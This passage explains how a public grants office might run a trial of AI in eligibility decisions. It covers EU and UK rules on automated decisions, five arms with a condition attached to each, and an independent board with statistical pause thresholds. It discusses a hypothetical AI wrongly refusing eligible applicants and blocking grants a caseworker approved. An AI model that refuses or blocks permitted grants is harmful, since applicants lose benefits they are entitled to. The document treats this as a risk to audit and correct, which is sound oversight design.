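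These rules cover systems that are not yet on the market or in service. An agency that compares advice with AI approval using a product it has already lawfully deployed is probably not conducting an Article 60 test. But if the agency adapts a general-purpose chatbot to judge eligibility, it may become the provider itself. Trying an unfinished system on some applicants can require their consent, while deploying a finished one for all of them may not, which resembles the attitude that Meyer and colleagues found.

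To check whether a structure leads to more refusals for disabled applicants or members of an ethnic minority, the agency needs sensitive personal data. The amendment extends the permission to use such data for detecting and correcting bias to organisations that deploy AI. The European Parliament and Council cited the risk that biased eligibility tools could shut groups out of public services. The permission applies only exceptionally and where the data are strictly necessary.

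### Decisions with no real human involvement

European data-protection law can also limit which approval structures are allowed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply when the person explicitly consents, a contract requires such a decision, or a law authorises it with safeguards.

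A decision may count as automated under EU law even if a person gives the final approval. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The situation is similar when an approver releases an AI's refusals without reading them, or when an office's drafts go out on Friday unless someone objects.

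When a grant needs approval from both the caseworker and the AI, the AI can block a grant the caseworker wants to pay, even though no person has decided to refuse it. If a second caseworker can overrule the AI's objection, a person makes the final decision.

Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there can more freely automate decisions that don't rely on sensitive data, but people must be able to contest a significant decision and obtain human intervention. The Act's rules on automated decisions depend on whether human involvement is "meaningful", so the invented office has a legal as well as a statistical reason to log whether approvers open the bank statement.

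### The grants office, arm by arm

The office's reviewer might attach the following conditions to each arm:

| Arm | Main concern | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | Applicants may lose a benefit they already have | Use it only if it is current practice, and keep every existing checklist |
| Advice | The caseworker follows a wrong recommendation without phoning | She writes the reason for each refusal herself |
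| Human approval | Unread refusals are in effect automated | Nothing takes effect until she has opened the evidence |
| AI approval | Objections delay eligible applicants | A second caseworker decides disputed refusals, and disputed grants go out after five days |
| AI alone | Nobody considers the applicant's circumstances | Run it silently, with no effect on decisions |

Silent running still uses personal data, so it needs a lawful basis and a contract that limits what the supplier may do with the files. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues removed names, contact details and identity numbers before the model processed a patient's notes. The grants office would also have to remove names from bank transactions, including the brother's, before the model processed them.

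### Who may stop the trial, and on what evidence

The people who run a trial want to finish it, so someone else should have the power to stop it. The Kenyan trial had an independent board that reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. Researchers had to report serious adverse events to the board within 48 hours. They set no rule for ending the trial early if the AI proved effective, reasoning that it advised clinicians and did not manage patients automatically.

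The invented office could appoint a statistician, a benefits lawyer and someone from a charity that helps applicants. They would see the results for each arm, while managers would not. Any one of them could pause an arm, but all three would have to agree to restart it.

The board's main evidence would be wrong refusals, since these do the most harm. Because it would check the data repeatedly, it would need a stricter threshold than the usual 5 percent. If it checked four times at 5 percent, it would have about a 13 percent chance of seeing a "significant" difference between two identical arms.

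Suppose that 8 percent of applications under unaided work end in a wrong refusal. For *n* audited applications in each arm, luck typically moves the difference between two arms by √(2 · *n* · 0.08 · 0.92) refusals. The board could pause advice or AI approval when its excess over unaided work reaches 2.5 times that amount:

| Audited applications per arm | Week | Pause if an AI arm has at least this many more wrong refusals |
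|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 31 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 43 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 53 |
| 4,000 | 14 | 61 |

If the structures were equally good, the chance of a false alarm in either AI arm at any of the four checks would be at most about 5 percent. If wrong refusals rose from 8 to 12 percent in one AI arm, the board would have about a three in four chance of noticing at the first check and would almost certainly notice by the second. About 40 extra households would have been wrongly refused in that arm before the first check, so the auditors must correct wrong refusals as they find them.

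Some faults justify pausing an arm of the trial without waiting for statistical evidence. If auditors discover that the AI counts money held for relatives as the applicant's savings, the board should pause the arm the same day and have every affected refusal reopened. It should do the same if the supplier changes the AI without notice, or if the wait for a second reading exceeds the five days the office promised.

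During a pause, applications return to the arrangement the office used before the trial. The office keeps the data from the paused arm and reports why it paused the arm, since other offices need to know if an arm harmed applicants.
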